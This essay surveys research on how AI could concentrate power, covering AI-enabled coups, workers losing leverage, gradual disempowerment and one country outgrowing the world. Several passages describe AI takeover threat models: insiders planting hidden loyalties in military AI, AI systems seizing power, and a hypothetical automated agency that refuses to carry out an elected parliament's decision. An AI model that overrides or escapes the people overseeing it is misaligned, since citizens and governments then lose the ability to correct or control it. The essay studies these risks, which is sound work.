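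Needing many people can protect against a coup. If a coup needs 1,000 people, and each has a 1 per cent chance of refusing and warning the authorities, the chance that nobody does is about 1 in 23,000 (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰). If machines reduce the number needed to 10, that chance rises to about 90 per cent. These figures assume that people decide independently. In practice, people are more willing to join a coup that they expect others to join, so the true difference would be smaller.

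The research group Forethought argues in a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups that AI could remove this protection. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers, officials and strategists, a small group could seize power without persuading anyone else. A head of state might commission AI systems that obey no one else, and an insider at an AI company might build a hidden loyalty into systems that the army later buys. A few people with sole access to AI much more capable than anyone else's could also use it to plan a coup or break into military computers.

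This route to domination doesn't require AI to produce most of the economy's output. A country could automate its army while most people still had jobs, and those workers could strike against the new rulers, as Germans did in 1920.

Armies still depend on people. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) notes that armed forces already use AI-controlled drones to kill, but that fully autonomous military robots were not yet in wide use in combat. A drone fleet also needs people to build, repair and supply it, and those people can refuse to work. Until robots can do that work, automation reduces the number of people a ruler depends on, but not to zero.

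In *Is democracy a fad?*, Garfinkel (2021) points out that nearly all states were dictatorships for about five thousand years and that democracy has been common for only about two hundred. Building on Acemoglu and Robinson's work, Garfinkel suggests that industrialisation made democracy less threatening to elites and refusing it more dangerous, because voters can divide up a landlord's estate more easily than a car factory, and because crowded cities and mass armies make unrest harder to contain. Automation could reverse both changes. People without work would have more reason to demand radical redistribution, and elites with automated police would have less reason to fear them. Garfinkel concludes that a major decline in democracy is more likely than not.

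The five thousand years of history are the weaker part of this case. Early states were mostly poor, agricultural and illiterate, and an automated society would resemble them only in the balance of force between rulers and ruled. The strength of the comparison depends on how much that balance matters, and theories of democratisation disagree about this.

### Could votes outlast the need for people?

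Votes, courts and habits can survive the conditions that produced them. Britain has had no serious threat of revolution for generations, yet nobody has tried to take the vote away from the poor. Acemoglu and Robinson's model depends on the vote lasting in this way. If workers had expected the rich to cancel it once the threat of revolution passed, it would have been as worthless to them as a promise of transfers.

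Acemoglu and Robinson assume in their model that the rich can't take away the vote. They justify this in a footnote by saying that excluding people from politics is difficult once they have voting rights and parties. Part of the difficulty is the trouble that the excluded could cause. In the past, a government that took away the vote in a quiet year had to expect another dangerous year later. A government with reliable automated forces might never face another dangerous year.

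Governments have sometimes taken the vote away even without such forces. In 1850 the French parliament disenfranchised 2.8 million men who had only recently gained the vote, and a coup ended the republic the next year. Aidt and Jensen also list reversals in Italy, Austria, Spain, Portugal and Germany between the world wars. Von Knebel cites research showing that only about one in five democracies that start to become more authoritarian avoid a complete breakdown. This suggests that courts and elections are much better at preventing a decline than at stopping one. It doesn't mean that democracies are generally fragile, because the figure leaves out those that never began to decline.

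Institutions probably have the best chance of lasting if officials, judges and soldiers keep enough control over automated forces to enforce the law against a ruler. It could help if developers made AI systems refuse illegal orders, or if important military actions needed several people's approval. A country would have to adopt such rules before it automated its forces, since a ruler who already had obedient machines would have no reason to accept the rules.

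### Using leverage while it lasts

Workers won't lose their leverage all at once. In the strike example, they could still stop 40 units of output after machines had taken over a third of their work, and they might use that power to prevent further automation. Sterri and Skjelbred's *Automation and Its Discontents* (*Philosophy of AI*) proposes mobilising labour movements around the world to demand a ban on research into the most advanced AI. The ban's main aim is to prevent AI from causing human extinction, but it would also preserve workers' leverage.

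Sterri and Skjelbred's plan depends on fast automation. If jobs disappear slowly, they argue, governments can calm people with small concessions, and workers may blame themselves for having the wrong skills. Sudden job losses would give workers in many countries the same grievance at the same time. They therefore suggest that supporters of a ban might at first have to speed up automation and oppose measures, such as a basic income, that would soften its effects.

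Sterri and Skjelbred acknowledge that mass unemployment could lead to an authoritarian backlash, international tension, or more skilled people willing to use AI for terrorism. The plan might also fail if workers discovered that some of its supporters had deliberately hastened job losses. Another objection is that AI could become dangerous before it replaces many workers. They reply that AI companies need profitable products to pay for research, so widespread automation will probably come first.

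Recent evidence from the United States counts against this plan. Most of AI's apparent effect on employment there has come from companies hiring fewer beginners, and Sterri and Skjelbred expect such slow, scattered change to prevent mobilisation. People who were never hired have no colleagues to strike with. The plan also harms the unemployed people it relies on, and a movement that opposed helping them would have trouble recruiting them.

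Anger may also fade. *Crisis without Collapse* (Ova, 2026) models revolt as possible only after a sharp fall in living standards and before people get used to it. If a loss feels half as bad every two years, and people stop being willing to revolt when it feels an eighth as bad as at first, revolt is possible for six years. Ova's own estimates give four to nine years. The model is speculative, but it suggests that a gradual loss of work might never make revolt possible.

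AI could make organising easier. A small union could use it to translate messages for members in ten countries, analyse an employer's accounts or prepare a legal case, all of which used to require paid staff. But in Ova's model, people join a risky protest only if they expect others to join. People in a crowded square can see each other, whereas people reading personalised news can share a grievance without knowing how many others have it. An AI service that told members how many colleagues had promised to strike could solve this problem, but the police could use similar tools to find the organisers. Better organisation also can't replace leverage already lost to automation, because it helps only while people have something to withhold.

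### How people react to losing work

We have more evidence about earlier kinds of automation than about AI. In *What is Work For?*, Jacobs (2026) reviews research linking earlier automation to support for right-wing populist parties, many of which don't favour more generous welfare. This is surprising if people who lose income vote for whoever promises to replace it. The same pattern has appeared even in countries that compensate displaced workers.

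Jacobs's explanation is that work gives people purpose, company and status as well as pay. In a survey of 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India, only 26 per cent of workers valued their jobs mainly for the money. One in five said they would keep their job even if offered a guaranteed income of 120 per cent of their salary to leave.

Workers who cared mainly about money had the most negative view of AI's political effects overall, and they most strongly supported redistribution and dismantling existing political institutions. But among people who expected AI to damage jobs in their industry, pessimism about politics and the belief that the system is "rigged" rose most in those who valued work for other reasons.

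The survey measured attitudes, mostly to job losses that people expected rather than ones they had suffered. It can't show whether fear of AI makes people distrust politics or distrustful people are more afraid of AI. But if the earlier pattern continues, many displaced workers will vote for leaders who promise to restore their status. Some of those leaders may weaken the courts and elections that people would need most once they could no longer strike.

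## An economy that runs without people: a route to permanent loss of control

People could also lose their influence without any leader trying to take it from them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how firms, officials and ordinary people could each hand work and decisions to AI for sensible reasons, until human choices made little difference to what happened. The paper argues that this disempowerment could become permanent.

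Kulveit and colleagues think the economy, culture and the state serve people fairly well at present for two reasons. People steer these systems on purpose, by voting, boycotting a company or going on strike, and the systems can't function without people. A bus company needs drivers who are well enough to work and passengers who can pay, even if its directors don't care about either group. The researchers suspect that this dependence matters more than deliberate steering, and that people overlook it because nobody has ever lived in a society without it.

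### Earning and spending

Kulveit and colleagues note that consumer spending is about 70 per cent of GDP in the United States, and that about 60 per cent of GDP goes to workers. They describe this labour share as stable for over a century. Recent falls make that doubtful, but the exact number doesn't matter to their point, which is that people earn money by making things and then determine what firms make by spending it.

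Suppose an economy produces $100 a day. Workers receive $60 and spend all of it, while owners receive $40 and spend $10 on themselves, so consumers buy 70 per cent of output. If the labour share falls to 10 per cent and each group still spends the same share of its income, workers spend $10 and owners spend $22.50 of their $90. Consumers now buy less than a third of output, and the owners, or the AI systems that invest for them, choose what to build with the rest.

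The consumer share would be a poor warning sign, however, because it could stay at 70 per cent even after most people had lost their economic leverage. This could happen if owners spent more on luxuries, or if the government taxed the owners and paid everyone an income.

Competition makes it hard for any one firm to refuse to automate. Employers also pay payroll taxes and minimum wages for people but not for AI. They can copy an AI system as soon as it is ready, whereas each new employee needs years of training. People may even stop learning skills they expect AI to replace. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025), an Oxford economist, gives the example of AlphaCode, a Google DeepMind system that did about as well as the median entrant in programming contests. Its 2023 successor beat 85 per cent of entrants. If that discourages students from learning to program, the same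 system might beat 95 per cent of the next generation without improving.

Carvalho thinks such losses could spread, because people learn from colleagues and neighbours and practice at one task helps with others. But Carvalho accepts that AI currently makes many workers more productive, and discouraged programmers might learn something else. A general collapse in human skill is therefore possible, but it is not a current trend.

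Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of economic disempowerment. In the milder one, people live well on dividends or government payments but direct a shrinking part of the economy. In the more extreme one, they can't afford necessities because AI outbids them for land and energy. If a field earns $2,000 a year growing wheat and would earn $20,000 powering a data centre, the price of wheat would have to rise tenfold for farming to pay as much. People on a fixed payment could not afford bread at that price, though someone who owned part of the data centre might.

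### Ideas that no longer need people

In this account, culture is a competition between ideas and habits that spread from person to person. Some spread because they are useful, like recipes, and others because they exploit people's weaknesses. The harm they can do is limited because they need living people to spread them. If a belief led its followers to stop eating, it would stop spreading once they died. But if AI systems wrote, recommended and passed on most of what people read, a harmful idea could keep spreading after the people it harmed had died.

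Kulveit and colleagues offer "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023, as an early example. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers reported them, and the reports became training data for later models. Other companies' models could then take on the same personality after a few lines of prompting. AI systems can evidently carry a cultural pattern that nobody designed. But Sydney spread because people found it fascinating, so it is not an example of a culture that runs without them.

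Human values could lose influence before AI replaces anyone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models, predicts that workers will at first have to compete with teams of people and AI assistants. A faster team will win the business even if its work expresses different values from those people would express on their own. For example, a newspaper whose reporters accept most of an AI model's suggestions could drive out a slower rival, although both still employ reporters.

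### Law without discretion

Besides taxpayers, soldiers and police, a state needs people to make and apply its laws. An official can often make an exception when a rule would have an absurd result for a disabled claimant. If AI systems drafted, interpreted and applied the law, that discretion could disappear. Laws might also become too complicated for anyone to understand without AI, since nobody would need to keep them readable. Elections could continue, but politicians would rely on AI to tell them what to pass, how to write it and what the existing law meant.

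The kinds of job that AI takes over may therefore matter more than the number. Jess Whittlestone, in *Maybe job displacement is an extreme risk*, asks whether some jobs in politics, the economy and infrastructure should stay human so that people keep control. Replacing a judge with AI would cost no more income than replacing any other equally well-paid worker, but it would take much more power away from people.

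### How one loss leads to another

Governments regulate markets, and public opinion restrains governments, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence also runs the other way, so a healthy system may not correct a failing one. For decades, the tobacco industry used its money to shape both laws and attitudes to smoking. *Extreme power concentration a map and research directions* similarly says that economic, military and ideological power all tend to turn into political power.

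A remedy can also move the problem elsewhere. An income from the state makes displaced workers less poor but leaves them dependent on the state. If the state regulates AI-made media to protect citizens from manipulation, it gains influence over what voters believe.

The tobacco example can also support the opposite conclusion, because it shows that strong economic interests can lose even after decades of success. Doctors, courts and voters eventually turned against smoking, and the industry's money did not stop them. But this happened in societies that still needed people in every role, so the example can't settle what would happen in one that didn't.

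### From an accountancy firm to a government that cannot change course

None of this requires an AI system to plot against anyone. Each system can do exactly what its operators ask, while the operators respond to prices, rivals and voters. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* stresses that the first organisations to adopt AI would experience success, which is why others would copy them. In an imaginary democracy, the process might go like this:

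1. An accountancy firm replaces 900 of its 1,000 staff with AI because a rival has cut its prices by 40 per cent. Other firms follow, and universities close their accounting courses.
2. The same happens in most industries. The government loses its wage taxes and comes to rely on taxes from AI companies. It pays every citizen an income, and gives the companies the land and electricity they ask for.
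3. The tax office, courts and police automate, because AI is cheaper and makes fewer mistakes. To stop politicians from meddling, parliament puts these services under an independent automated agency, with instructions to protect economic growth and public order.
4. Growth is fast and crime is low. Ministers who overrule the agency's advice get worse results, so they stop doing it.
5. The agency halves the citizens' income to pay for power stations. Voters elect a party that promises to restore the payments and abolish the agency.
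6. The agency finds that this would reduce growth and, as its instructions require, declines to carry it out. No human police officer is left to enforce parliament's decision.

People lose skills throughout this story, and *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) warns that a society can forget how to maintain systems it still depends on. But lost skills alone would not make the process irreversible, because the new government could keep the AI running while it trained accountants and officials, perhaps using AI to teach them.

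The process becomes irreversible in the third stage, when the agency takes control of the police. Until then, parliament could repeal its own law and human officers would enforce the repeal. Afterwards, the people who want to reverse the process control neither the AI systems' instructions nor any force that could change them. Nothing would look different on the day of the takeover, and citizens might not discover that they had lost the power to reverse the process until they tried to use it years later.

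A parliament could avoid this by keeping a human police force or a reliable way to shut the agency down. The story therefore shows that people could permanently lose control without a coup or a rebellious machine, but it doesn't show that this is likely.

### Permanent, or only unjust?

A state that ignores its people is unjust, but not necessarily an existential catastrophe. Apartheid South Africa denied most of its people the vote for decades, but its economy needed their work, and their strikes helped bring about the free election of 1994.

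*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* sets two conditions for permanent disempowerment: people lose meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation, and they lose every realistic means of regaining it. People can keep their influence without supervising every machine, as long as they can challenge decisions, change objectives and replace the systems. Concentrated power alone doesn't meet either condition. Two countries could both have AI in every ministry and look identical, even if only one of their parliaments could still dismiss the AI.

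The same work separates existential outcomes that follow a civilisation-scale catastrophe from those that happen without one. Suppose the chance of an AI-related catastrophe is 10 per cent, and humanity would avoid any permanent loss in 80 per cent of such cases. The existential risk from catastrophes is then 2 per cent. If there is also a 3 per cent chance of permanent disempowerment without a catastrophe, the total existential risk is 5 per cent. Someone who studied only catastrophes would miss more than half of that risk.

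Kulveit and colleagues explain how people might lose influence in much more detail than why they could never regain it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that gradual scenarios all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A financial crash or a long shortage of chips could give people years in which their work mattered again. The claim that the loss would be permanent is therefore the least certain part of the case, although the automated agency shows one way it could happen.

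Permanent disempowerment could also be comfortable. Kulveit and colleagues would still count it as an enormous loss, because people could no longer direct the world's resources towards ends they had chosen. In a comment on Kulveit's forum post announcing the paper, Matthew Barnett suggests that a peaceful loss of power might be good from an impartial point of view. He compares it to the decline of the aristocracy during the Industrial Revolution, which few people regret.

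But the aristocrats' descendants became citizens with the same rights as everyone else, while people disempowered by AI might have no enforceable rights. The comparison also holds only if whoever takes over has a life worth caring about. 80,000 Hours raises the possibility that AI systems with no conscious experience would replace humanity, which would remove most of the future's value. Humanity might decide to hand the future to AI systems it considered worthy successors, but that would be very different from handing it over by accident.

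### Whether an economy needs human buyers

Many people doubt that owners would let this happen, because companies need customers who have money to spend. *Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy* (Saint-Paul, 2025), a paper for the labour-economics institute IZA, examines whether owners would protect the market for their products.

In Saint-Paul's model, everyone buys goods in the same order, from necessities to luxuries, until their money runs out. Mass production is cheaper than traditional methods, but each mass producer needs skilled staff to run the business, and the salaries of these staff create a middle class that can afford luxuries. When AI takes over the skilled work, the producers save on salaries, but the middle class disappears and everyone who isn't an owner earns the same unskilled wage.

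Suppose that this wage is $100 a week, that every good sells for $10 and that mass production costs $5. The government can tax profits and share the money equally among workers:

| | No tax | 40% tax on profits |
|---|---|---|
| Worker's weekly income | $100 | $125 |
| Goods each worker buys | 10 | 12.5 |
| Profit per worker on the most basic good | $5 | $3 |
| Profit per worker on the twelfth good | $0 | $3 |
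| Total profit per worker | $50 | $37.50 |

The maker of the twelfth good wants the tax, because without it nobody could afford the product. The makers of the first ten goods already sell to everyone, so the tax would only lose them money. If a luxury producer decided policy, workers would receive a basic income, or, where the state couldn't collect enough tax, the government would restrict AI to preserve skilled jobs. If producers competed by offering policymakers money, the makers of necessities would outbid the rest and there would be no redistribution. The makers of necessities would try to block AI only if they expected it to bring high taxes.

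Owners as a group therefore can't be relied on to keep customers prosperous, even when some owners would otherwise go out of business. The outcome is more hopeful in one of Saint-Paul's extensions, where luxury producers may pay enough to keep AI out if owners care about staying in business as well as about profit.

People in the model still earn an unskilled wage, so its economy is not fully automated. If they earned nothing, the same formula would give no mass market at any tax rate, because Saint-Paul leaves out what owners and governments buy. Those purchases could keep a fully automated economy running. A government could order missiles from an automated factory, which would buy metal from an automated smelter, which would buy ore from an automated mine.

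Owners might not even need a market. Carvalho imagines a rich family that owns a car factory and converts it to make robots, which then grow the family's food and build its houses. The family sells nothing, so there is no sale, wage or profit to tax. The government could still tax the land or the robots if it could force the family to pay. An economy can run without most people being able to buy what it produces, as long as someone or something decides what to produce.

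### A few people in charge, or nobody

The family with the robot factory controls it, but nobody controls the automated agency. The philosopher Adam Bales makes a similar distinction in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, between a group that uses AI to seize power, a world that has become too complex for people to shape, and AI systems that seize power themselves. Most people might be equally powerless in all three. But a ruling group can change its mind, quarrel or die, and its successors could share power again. If no person can alter what the AI systems do, people cannot regain power by persuading or overthrowing a ruler.

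Carvalho worries most about rule by a few, which the paper presents as a tail risk, meaning an unlikely but extremely bad outcome. Feudal lords were brutal, but they needed peasants to grow their food and stewards to run their estates. An elite with robots would need neither, and might come to see no reason for the rest of the population to exist.

Carvalho considers the effect of colonialism on indigenous societies the closest precedent. Colonial governments took people's land and children and suppressed their rituals and ways of making a living. Many communities then could not maintain their old way of life or succeed in the new economy, and addiction and other social problems followed. Carvalho fears that mass unemployment could similarly destroy skills, role models and social ties.

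The comparison fits best where settlers wanted the land but had little use for its inhabitants' labour, as in much of Australia and North America. It fits less well in that colonial governments used deliberate violence, while AI companies mostly offer services that people choose to buy. The loss was also not total. Kulveit and colleagues note that many indigenous cultures in North America are in some ways more vibrant than ever, though marginal within the states that surround them. They use this to illustrate the milder kind of disempowerment, in which human culture flourishes but no longer has much effect on the world.

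In *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass*, the blogger Borretti doubts that rule by a few would last. Borretti argues that once AI did all the work, rich shareholders would hold only legal documents that the state could cancel. Governments today have a reason to respect property, because people work and invest less if they expect the state to rob them. But an obedient AI system would keep working as before after the state seized the company. In a war, the government would probably take the factories, and shareholders without an army could not stop it.

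A government's power to seize AI companies is a good reason not to expect shares in them to guarantee anyone's future. A government that still answered to voters could also use that power to return control to the public, but one that did not would only replace one small group of rulers with another.

Borretti expects AI to take over from government officials next, leaving presidents and ministers with ceremonial roles. People need sleep and think slowly, so a state that let AI make its military decisions would defeat one that relied on human generals.

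However, rulers don't always give up control to gain speed. Governments with nuclear weapons have generally left the decision to launch them to humans, even though missiles can arrive within half an hour. Borretti's last step also assumes that states face dangerous rivals. A state with a secure lead, or a reliable treaty with its competitors, could accept slower human decisions. Strong competition between states therefore makes it more likely that nobody ends up in charge, while if one state wins, lasting rule by a few people becomes more likely.

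### Whether owners, voters or aligned AI could prevent it

People can receive the income from AI systems without controlling them. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours suggested to David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, that if people own all the AI systems, the profits go to people, so humanity as a whole doesn't become poorer. That is correct, but someone with $10,000 of shares in a stock market worth $50 trillion has only one vote in five billion, and would have little idea how an automated company should change. Even a majority of shareholders might hesitate to intervene. 80,000 Hours describes a board that overrules its AI's strategy and sees the share price collapse because the AI's strategy was better.

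Voters are in a stronger position than shareholders because they can change the law for every company at once. Their power lasts as long as somebody will enforce election results. In the story of the automated agency, voters lost control because parliament had given enforcement away, not because they had lost their jobs.

Another objection is that AI capable of running the whole economy could probably also overpower humanity, or help a small group to do so, and that this would happen first. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that faster disasters are possible, but still considers gradual disempowerment a major danger in any world that avoids them. He doubts that humans would survive long after losing control in this way. If there were a 20 per cent chance of an earlier disaster, and a 10 per cent chance of gradual disempowerment in the remaining cases,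 the overall chance of gradual disempowerment would be 8 per cent instead of 10. The objection is a reason to work on sudden dangers first, but it only slightly lowers the estimated risk of the gradual one.

Tom Davidson's *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* questions whether handing decisions to aligned AI would be bad. People are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and better decisions by AI could give them more of what they want. A patient who follows a good doctor's advice has more control over the illness. Davidson also asks why people couldn't deal with problems as they appeared, since a gradual process gives more warning than a coup or a sudden AI takeover. Aligned AI systems could also warn their users where the process was heading.

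This would help a great deal if somebody could act on the warning, but AI that is aligned with its operators serves each of them separately. Suppose an AI adviser correctly tells the directors of the accountancy firm that widespread automation will leave the public powerless. If they alone keep their 1,000 staff, the firm goes bankrupt and other firms continue to automate. Every firm would still have reason to automate, even if all of them received the same honest advice.

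They would need an agreement that binds them all. AI could also help here, and Kulveit and colleagues suggest developing AI delegates to represent people's interests and tools to help groups bargain. Within one country, a government could pass a law, as governments did to limit working hours when no single factory could afford to do so alone. But the law would not bind foreign firms, which could keep automating and take customers from the country's own firms. Kulveit and colleagues fear that the strongest economies might then be the ones whose people had the least control.

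## Industrial Britain and the question whether one country could outgrow the world

A country that led the world in AI might gain power over other countries as well as over its own people. The fourth step of the argument is that a state's strength will depend less on its population and more on its AI and compute. Industrial Britain is a partial precedent. In 1700 it produced about 3 per cent of the world's output, while India and China each produced more than seven times as much, yet in the nineteenth century Britain ruled India and defeated China. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson considers whether AI could make one country's economy far larger than all the others combined.

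### Britain, China and India

Economic historians often start from Angus Maddison's estimates of world output and Paul Bairoch's estimates of world manufacturing:

| | Britain | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of world output, 1700 | 3% | 22% | 24% |
| 1820 | 5% | 33% | 16% |
| 1870 | 9% | 17% | 12% |
| 1913 | 8% | 9% | 8% |
| Share of world manufacturing, 1750 | 2% | 33% | 25% |
| 1860 | 20% | 20% | 9% |
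| 1913 | 14% | 4% | 1% |

The figures look more precise than they are. Maddison put Chinese income per head at $600 in every benchmark year from 1500 to 1820, so the early Chinese shares mostly reflect estimates of population. If income per head in 1820 was actually a fifth lower, China produced 28 per cent of world output rather than 33. Bairoch had to guess how much cloth people made at home. But no plausible correction would remove the main pattern: Britain's share of world manufacturing rose about tenfold in little over a century, while India's fell by two-thirds.

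In *What made Britannia great?*, Clark (2006) asks whether the Industrial Revolution made Britain a world power. Maddison's figures suggest it was only part of the reason. British output grew about 9.4-fold between 1700 and 1870, because the population grew 3.7-fold and income per head 2.5-fold. Industry helped feed and employ the extra people, so the effects of industry and population growth are hard to separate. Still, more than half the growth came from having more workers, and AI could add workers far faster than births can.

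Military strength is harder to measure with one number. According to the figures in Paul Kennedy's *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers*, Britain had 42 per cent of the warship tonnage of the eight leading naval powers in 1880, but fewer soldiers and sailors than France, Germany or Russia. Neither China nor India was among the eight. China had lost the Opium War of 1839 to 1842 when its economy was still several times the size of Britain's. British steam gunboats could travel up Chinese rivers against the current, and China had no effective defence against them.

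Industrialisation explains Britain's defeat of China much better than its conquest of India. The East India Company won control of Bengal in 1757, before Britain had many factories, and it conquered most of India with Indian troops. By 1857 its armies had more than 200,000 Indian soldiers and only about 40,000 Europeans. In both cases a country's share of world output was a poor guide to its military strength. A country with advanced AI might likewise dominate others long before it produced most of the world's output.

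According to *British Economic Growth and Development*, other countries grew faster than Britain after 1870 because they could copy what it had already done, and by the early twentieth century the United States had the highest income per head. Even at its peak, Britain produced less than a tenth of the world's output.

### How a lead could widen

Countries have recently doubled their output about every 30 years. If two countries grow at the same steady rate, the larger one stays larger by the same factor. Davidson expects this to change after full automation. A country today can use extra output to buy more machines, but not to add people to run them. If it could buy robots and AI systems that did all the work, including research, a bigger economy would have more workers and researchers, so it would grow faster.

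Davidson illustrates this with the equation

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is an economy's starting size, t is time in years and k reflects how strongly size speeds up growth. The growth rate at any moment is k times current output, so an economy that doubles in size also doubles its growth rate. Suppose that k is 0.01 and that two economies start with sizes of 2 and 1:

| Year | Larger economy | Its growth rate | Smaller economy | Its growth rate | Ratio |
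|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2% | 1 | 1% | 2 to 1 |
| 25 | 4 | 4% | 1.33 | 1.3% | 3 to 1 |
| 40 | 10 | 10% | 1.67 | 1.7% | 6 to 1 |
| 49 | 100 | 100% | 1.96 | 2% | 51 to 1 |

The smaller economy nearly doubles in 49 years, much as it might have without AI, but ends up with 2 per cent of the total. The equation gives the larger economy infinite output in year 50. That is impossible, so the equation can describe growth only until a shortage of energy, land or something else slows it.

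Accelerating growth can widen the gap in output between two countries even if both follow the same path and one is just further along it. At 3 per cent growth, a country with 50 per cent more output than its rival is about 14 years ahead. If both later reach a stage where output doubles every two years, the same 14-year lead equals seven doublings, and the leader produces 128 times as much as its rival.

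### Trade, and whether anyone could reach half

In the example, each economy grows in isolation. Countries that trade share the benefits of each other's size, so the comparison should be between trading blocs. If the United States had 25 per cent of world output and refused to trade, the others could trade among themselves and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that the leader must start with more than half of world output. This assumes that everyone has equally good AI. In the equation, the economy with the larger k × Y₀ pulls ahead, so a country with a quarter of world output could still outgrow the rest if its k were more than three times theirs.

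Davidson thinks that the United States could plausibly come to produce more than half of the world's output. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a similar rise would take the United States from about 25 to about 70 per cent. Since a 25 per cent share can't grow eightfold, in a footnote Davidson multiplies American output by eight relative to the rest of the world's. That changes the ratio from 1:3 to 8:3, which gives the United States 73 per cent.

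That arithmetic is sound, but the eightfold rise runs from 1 per cent of world output in 1500 to 8 per cent in 1900, and more than half of that period came before the Industrial Revolution. On Maddison's figures, British output rose only about 3.4-fold relative to the rest of the world's from 1700 to 1870. The same relative rise would take the United States to 53 per cent of world output and China, which now produces about 20 per cent, to 46 per cent. The British precedent is therefore compatible with an American majority but gives little reason to expect one.

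A group of allies could reach half of world output more easily than a single country could. By Davidson's figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together already produce just over half. They would fall below half if almost any of them left.

### Supply chains

No country makes everything it needs to grow. The most advanced chips, for example, require lithography machines from ASML, a Dutch company, and a country that stopped trading would have to rediscover much of what ASML knows. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade cuts every country's output to a third. With growth of 3 per cent a year, recovery would take 37 years, which would be a disaster. But if output doubles every year, recovery takes about 19 months, and a government might accept that in return for lasting dominance. It could also avoid the fall by separating its economy gradually.

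This reply depends on everyone losing the same proportion of their output. Suppose the leader has 60 per cent of world output, and the break cuts its output to a fifth of its former level but everyone else's to a third. The leader then has 47 per cent and can no longer outgrow the others. Suppliers like ASML would also know how much the leader needed them and could demand a large share of the gains.

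### Copying the leader

The objection Davidson takes most seriously is technological diffusion, the spread of a technology by trade, copying or theft. Japan and China each grew faster than the United States for long periods by adopting methods that already worked elsewhere. AI has spread in the same way. When OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1, it published a graph showing that the model did better when it used more computing power to think, and that graph alone helped others build similar systems. The Chinese company DeepSeek then built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training methods. Customers who buy access to an AI model can also train their own models on its answers, and anyone who buys a robot can take it apart to learn how it works.

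Davidson expects a leading country's companies to spread its technology abroad. If American AI could design excellent robots, the quickest way to build them would be to instruct workers in existing factories, most of which are outside the United States. An American AI company would earn a lot by advising a German manufacturer, and if it refused, a competitor would do so instead. The robots would then be in Germany, where the German government could tax them and German engineers could study them. To prevent this, the American government would have to forbid sales that made both its companies and its allies richer.

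Critics reply that secrets would be much easier to keep once AI did the research. Today thousands of employees know how a leading model works, and any of them can change jobs, gossip or spy. If the researchers were AI systems in one data centre, there might be nobody to recruit or bribe. They add that people elsewhere would need months to understand a new product, and by then it would be obsolete. Davidson accepts that spying would become harder but thinks countries learn more from products and publications than from spies, and that other countries would have good AI of their own to help them copy.

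Both sides could be right about different situations. Suppose rivals always copy a new technology one year after the leader develops it, so their output is always a year behind. If output grows by 3 per cent a year, the leader's is 3 per cent larger than theirs. If output doubles every year, the leader's is twice as large, and if it doubles every month, 4,096 times as large. Diffusion can prevent dominance only if copying speeds up along with growth. That seems likely if the rivals' AI is nearly as good as the leader's and unlikely if they have to rely on human engineers.

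### Whether allies would turn on each other

A bloc that outgrew the rest of the world might later split. Among 100 people with equal shares of output, 51 could trade only with each other and outgrow the other 49, but then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the other 25, and so on. Anyone who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc.

Davidson suggests several reasons why countries might go ahead anyway. The two strongest are that a bloc of democracies might share an ideology that no smaller group within it could invoke against the rest, and that a single country's government could stop part of its economy from breaking away. The second is less reassuring for the country's citizens, because a government that could do without their work might itself lead the smaller group that left them behind.

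Davidson concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the world, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. Most likely, the United States and its allies would extend their controls on chip exports to leave authoritarian countries behind. A small group that had seized power in the leading country might also try, since it could use obedient AI to enforce the restrictions.

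Davidson thinks a single company is less likely to outgrow the world than a country is. A company that began with $1 trillion of factories, robots and other physical capital, and had nine months before a rival caught up with its AI, would have to double its capital every month to exceed the roughly $400 trillion in the rest of the world. Davidson estimates that physical capital would at first take about a year to double, though the doubling time might be shorter if AI first became far better than people at research.

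### First invention or wide adoption

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries rise much more by adopting a general-purpose technology throughout their economies than by inventing it first. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemicals and made most of the world's synthetic dyes. But the United States trained far more mechanical engineers, used machine tools to make everything from sewing machines to bicycles, and became the leading economy. In the 1980s, many Americans feared that Japan would overtake their country because it dominated consumer electronics and memory chips. In Ding's account, Japan fell behind because American firms of all kinds adopted computers more widely.

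The evidence on how Britain lost its lead only partly supports Ding. *British Economic Growth and Development* attributes the rise of the United States and Germany more to services and the movement of workers out of farming than to changes in relative manufacturing productivity. This fits Ding's claim that no single industry decides which country leads, but it also means that machine tools can explain less of the two countries' rise.

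If Ding is right about AI, a country with the second-best models could become more powerful than the country that invented the best ones by putting its own to use in more hospitals, factories and ministries. But the theory assumes that adoption is slow and depends on skilled people. AI that could redesign a factory and train its staff would do much of the work that American engineers did in the 1890s. Some obstacles, such as licensing rules and old buildings, would remain.

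Adoption could also strengthen a lead. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, models two competing blocs that differ in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and how much hardware they have. Copying shrinks these gaps, but wide use of AI produces experience that improves it, better AI encourages wider use, and the extra income pays for more hardware. For example, suppose copying removes 20 per cent of the gaps in quality and use each year, but each gap also widens the other by 30 per cent of its own size. If both gaps started at 100, they would reach 110 after a year and keep growing by 10 per cent a year. The leader could then pull away even if AI never designed its own successors.

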